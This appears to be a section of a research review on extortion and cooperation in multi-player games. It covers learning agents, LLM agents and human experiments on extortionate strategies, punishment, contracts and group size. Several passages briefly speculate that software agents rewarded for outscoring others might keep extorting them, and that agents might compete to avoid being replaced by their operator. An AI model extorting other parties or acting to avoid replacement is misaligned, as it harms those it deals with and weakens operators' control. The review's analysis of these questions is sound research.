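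In one simple three-player game, each player chooses one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose one player always makes the same choice. The other two do best if they both choose the opposite action, but if only one of them does so, it gets nothing. Learners that adjusted their strategies in small steps ended up copying the first player unless they both started out choosing the opposite action.

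A longer game gave the same result with neural networks. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must give one to another player or discard it. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1. Two players can share the prize by exchanging chips, but each does better by receiving chips without returning any. Across ten seeds, independent learners stopped giving chips away, and all three tied. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied the first player's behaviour, the first player learned to give chips to the program, and the two won together.

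Contracts helped the learners form alliances without such a program. At each step, a player could propose an exchange of actions with a partner, and matching proposals became binding. When two of the three players could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could sign them, they competed for partners.

Contracts enforced by fines also worked, but the players needed help learning to use them. Early in training, they broke contracts by accident, were fined, and learned not to sign any. Hughes and colleagues overcame this by sometimes placing pairs in random contracts during training. The players then learned to keep their promises and sign useful contracts, though they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

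Victims of extortion have the same need for an agreement, whether they want to comply or refuse together. These experiments suggest that naive learners will not reach one unless they already have a reliable partner or a way to enforce promises.

There is less evidence about language models. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says the literature lacks an analysis of coalitions among them, and cites an earlier study whose groups of two or three agents were too small to show how coalitions form. Language models sometimes cooperate without being trained to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), they tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, both when sharing network resources and when acting as competing firms. This happened when the prompts covered several rounds and described a non-zero-sum game, and the results varied by model.

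Language models may stop cooperating before a game ends. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models playing public goods games moved towards defection in the final rounds. The wording of the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model.

### Assigning blame

Agents willing to reward cooperation and punish defection also need to know whose behaviour to respond to. For this reason, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) limited their method in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* to two players and left larger groups to future work. With one opponent, their agent knows who defected and can punish that player. It learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one, and switches between them depending on how it expects its opponent to respond. A single such agent can lead an ordinary learner to cooperate.

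Advantage Alignment, another shaping method, works in larger groups without assigning blame to individuals. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied it to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The method changes an agent's advantage, the number that training uses to measure how much better an action was than expected. If Aᵢ(t) is agent i's ordinary advantage at time t, training uses

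Aᵢ(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of agent i's earlier advantages] × [sum of the other agents' advantages at time t].

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. Training reinforces actions that help the others if agent i has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt them if it has done worse. This response depends on the agent's own past results and is the same towards every other agent, whoever caused those results.

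Duque and colleagues increased the number of agents from two to ten, with ten seeds for each setting. Ordinary learners trained to maximise everyone's total reward failed to find the best outcome for the group once there were more than four agents. Duque and colleagues suspect that it had become too hard to attribute changes in the total to particular agents' actions. Advantage Alignment kept the group's wealth high with up to ten agents.

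Every agent used the method, so this success does not show that one agent can shape a large group of naive learners. All the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, so only two networks were learning however many agents there were. The method also has a bias towards cooperation early in training, when agents tend to underestimate future rewards. Their results then look better than expected, and training favours actions that help the others. The bias fades as the estimates improve.

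In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let each agent punish another directly by giving up some of its own reward to fine it. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would harm it most, given what everyone else is doing. It then fines agents that take those actions, with larger fines for more harmful actions.

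In a public goods game, fines get round the problem that withholding a contribution hurts everyone. A player who withholds a contribution of 1 saves 1 − r/n, but each of the n − 1 other players can impose a fine. If they all do, each fine only has to exceed

(1 − r/n)/(n − 1).

Tang and colleagues used a game with five players and r = 3, where the minimum fine that deters defection is 0.1. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried. With r = 1.6, the minimum falls from 0.2 in a pair to 0.09 in a group of ten, so a larger group can deter defection with a smaller fine from each player.

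Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four more complex games, again with five seeds. They replaced the trained detector with a random network to see how much detecting defection mattered. The table shows the group's total reward from the game.

| Game | Agents | Trained detector | Random detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 19.0 | 0.01 |
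| Foraging | 12 | 439.3 | 60.6 |

Punishment is of little use if agents cannot recognise defection. The random detector was just as damaging in the two-player Coin Game, so the results do not show that recognising defection becomes harder in groups.

An extortioner who never changes her strategy might escape this kind of punishment. To avoid wasting money, the agents punish a player less often when earlier fines have not reduced that player's defections. In tests against a player that always defected, they punished it often at first, then gradually stopped.

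## Experiments with people

People may learn, as a naive learner does, that they earn more by cooperating with an extortioner. But many people refuse terms they consider unfair, even when refusing lowers their own payoff. The agents in the experiments above trained only on payoffs, not on fairness.

### Students against computer programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in units of ten cents. The students knew neither the length of the game nor that their opponent was a program. Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5 (slopes of 1/3 and 2/3). The other two were generous, with the same slopes.

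| Program | Students | Its average payoff (cents per round) | Its payoff if a student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. A third of these students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

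The students may have had too little time to work out that cooperating earned them more, since the programs chose their moves partly at random. But the generous programs were just as complex and gave students a similar incentive to cooperate. In a long game against the strongly extortionate program, a student who always cooperates earns about 9 cents a round more than one who always defects, compared with about 8 cents more against the strongly generous program.

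Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski conclude that many students gave up money to punish the extortioner. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated in 10% fewer of the rounds lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Refusal hurt the extortioner more than the student, as with an unbending strategy, but these programs could not adapt. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A student facing a generous program could maximise his own payoff and reach equal payoffs by the same behaviour, but one facing an extortioner had to choose between them.

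Simple reciprocity may also explain much of the difference. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. A player who followed these averages would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, close to the actual rates. The averages come from the same games, so this is not an independent test. Still, the match suggests that people can resist extortion just by responding to the last move, without noticing the unequal totals.

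Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would comply under different conditions. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs with 256 students, who played either 60 or 500 rounds. They told half the students that the opponent was a computer program.

Extortion scored higher than generosity only when students knew they faced a program and played 500 rounds. In that case, extortion averaged 2.94 points a round and generosity averaged 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and the extortioner averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds, more than players get from mutual cooperation. When students did not know they faced a program, playing 500 rounds left the extortioner worse off because cooperation fell as the game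 went on.

Knowing that the opponent is a program could matter because people care less about fairness when the other side is a machine, or because they see no point in holding out against something that cannot relent. The experiment does not separate these explanations. A naive learner would not hold out over fairness or in the hope that its opponent would relent, so the long games against a known program are the best guide to how it would respond, although software can train for far more than 500 rounds.

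### When people try to extort each other

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some pairs, one chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win the bonus, and the rest had no bonus.

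Without a bonus, players cooperated 55% of the time, and some played much as a generous strategy would. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35%. Eighteen players were the only ones in their games who could win the bonus, and ten of them won it. Becks and Milinski classified most of these winners as extortioners, because their partners gained by cooperating but the winners gained more.

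The partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in pairs that were not offered one, so only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. A software agent rewarded for beating others as well as for its own score might have a similar reason to keep extorting.

People will also extort without a bonus if the game gives them the opportunity. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a trust game in which only the second player can gain by extortion. If both players cooperate, each gets 4. If only the first cooperates, the first gets 0 and the second gets 6. If the first defects, both get 1. This is not strictly a social dilemma, because the first player does best by cooperating when the second player does.

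Extortion also has a looser meaning here, in which the second player earns more than 4 by sometimes defecting, but still cooperates often enough to make cooperation the first player's best reply. For example, if the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 75% of the time, the second earns 4.5 on average and the first earns 3.

The 112 students kept the same role throughout but met a new partner each round. In one setting, first players saw only what the second player had done in the previous round. In the other, they saw how often the second player had cooperated across all earlier rounds.

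When first players see only the last move, extortion cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium. If they forgive every defection, the second player does better by always defecting. If they respond to each defection by defecting, a second player who cooperates 75% of the time averages about 3.6, less than the 4 from always cooperating. When first players see the whole record, they can accept a cooperation rate of 75% and refuse anything lower, which gives the second player a reason to keep to that rate.

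The results closely matched this prediction. Students first chose a move each round, and later submitted a rule for a computer to play. When the whole record was visible, 34% of second players earned more than 4 by choosing each move, and 59% did so by submitting a rule. When only the last move was visible, none did, although many still tried. In a group, an extortioner may similarly need others to recognise a steady but unequal policy instead of reacting to each defection.

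D'Arcangelo and colleagues report that all the first players whose behaviour they could classify accepted some extortion when they saw the whole record. About a fifth would cooperate even with someone who cooperated only 25% of the time, which left them no better off than defecting. People are usually less tolerant in the ultimatum game. One reason for the difference may be that partners changed every round. A first player who refused someone who cooperated 75% of the time gave up 2 points, and if the refusal led that partner to cooperate more, mostly other players would benefit.

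### Power over two partners

In theory, an extortioner who plays a separate game with each victim can extort each of them as easily as if there were only one. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested a similar arrangement with 167 students. In each group, one player played a separate 60-round prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. In 29 of the 46 groups, this player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with a student who was waiting and earning nothing.

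Separate games led to very little extortion unless the central player could also replace partners. Only one of the 17 central players who couldn't replace partners was an extortioner, defined as a player who cooperated clearly less than their partners while still making cooperation profitable for them. There were 13 extortioners among the 29 who could replace partners. These 13 cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. They earned 27.1 cents per game each round, compared with 22.1 for the other central players who could replace partners and 16.1 for their own partners.

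Replacement raised the cost of refusal, since a partner who held out could end up with nothing instead of the 10 cents from mutual defection. It also made the partners compete, because central players replaced the less cooperative partner 61% of the time and the more cooperative one 21% of the time. Each partner therefore had a reason to cooperate more than the other, unlike the victims in a public goods game. Software agents competing for a place in a system would have the same incentive if its operator could replace them, provided they learn from being replaced or can foresee it.

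### Representatives in a climate game

The experiment closest to extortion in a larger group used a game about preventing dangerous climate change. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), each player started with €40 and could put some of it into a common account over ten rounds. If the group reached a target equal to half of its total money, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing the rest.

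The experiment put 630 students into 15 groups of six people, 15 groups of eighteen people, and 15 groups of six "countries" with three people each. Each country had one representative who decided for all three members. The computer chose the representatives at random for the first game, and the members elected them before the second and third games.

Milinski and colleagues called players selfish if they gave less than half of their money. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had given less than those who lost. Of 42 selfish representatives who won re-election, 34 were selfish again in the next game. The table shows in how many groups other members gave enough extra to cover the shortfall.

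| Type of group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Eighteen people | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Six representatives | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Milinski and colleagues identify the selfish players as extortioners because they consistently gave less and often got others to make up the difference. The second reason is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any group that reaches the target despite some low contributors must have others who gave more, even if the low contributors never responded to anyone. The fair players increased their contributions from game to game while the selfish ones did not, which is better evidence of extortion. The apparent failure of extortion in groups of eighteen is also uncertain, since the differences in how often the three kinds of group reached the target in the third game were not statistically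 significant.

The target gives victims a stronger reason to comply than a public goods game does. Near the end, a player who could cover the last few euros but refuses will probably lose everything. Representatives may also help, because they reduce eighteen people to six decision-makers, each with a larger effect on the outcome. But voters also chose people who left more of the cost to others.

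### Group size and strategic uncertainty

Victims who want to act together have to rely on each other, and this may be harder in a larger group even if the incentives stay the same. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) tested this without an extortioner, using 142 people in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each person played 21 games, which lasted a minute on average, and could change their move at any time.

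A player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated. In the basic version, everyone got 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6. These numbers were the same for every group size, so if everyone else used grim trigger, which defects forever once anyone has defected, a player had the same incentive to cooperate in a group of nine as in a pair.

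Cooperation fell steadily as groups got larger, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, averaged over three versions of the payoffs. In the version where a lone defector got 22, the effect of group size was not statistically significant. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more over successive games, but larger groups did not. In separate sessions, players who could choose any level of cooperation between none and full cooperated less than players who could choose only none or full, so being able to start small did not help them build trust.

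Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing which strategies the other players will choose. Suppose each player in a group of n uses either grim trigger or constant defection. If each of the others independently chooses grim trigger with probability p, they all do so with probability pⁿ⁻¹. With p = 0.9, that probability is 90% in a pair and 43% in a group of nine.

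The same model gives the lowest p at which trying to cooperate is worthwhile. With the basic payoffs and the length of these games, this threshold is about 0.2% in a pair, 12% in a group of four and 45% in a group of nine. The model therefore predicts the decline, but it also implies that even in a group of nine, a player who thought the others had a 50% chance of cooperating should have tried to cooperate.

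The experiment rules out a weaker incentive to keep cooperating as the explanation for the decline, but it does not prove that uncertainty accounts for all of it, because other things also changed with group size. One defection lowered a cooperating partner's payoff from 14 to 6 in a pair, but only to 13 for each cooperator in a group of nine. Players in larger groups could also see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected.

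Communication can remove much of this uncertainty. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) also found less cooperation in groups of four than in pairs. In one version of the game, fewer than 1% of players cooperated at the start, but 95% did when they could exchange messages beforehand, and cooperation stayed at about 80% later in the game. Messages had no effect in a version where cooperation was only just an equilibrium.

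Victims of an extortioner could use messages to arrange a joint refusal, but only if each would want to keep the agreement as long as the others did. Without messages, if each victim independently refuses with probability 0.9, a group of three will all refuse 73% of the time, and a group of nine 39% of the time.

Boczoń and colleagues also considered players who expect all the others to make the same choice, in which case a larger group creates no extra uncertainty. The students' behaviour over repeated play fitted the assumption of independent choices better. Software agents that are copies of one trained model might be closer to the same-choice case, since they would tend to respond alike to the same situation. Agents that different developers had trained separately would face uncertainty more like the students'.
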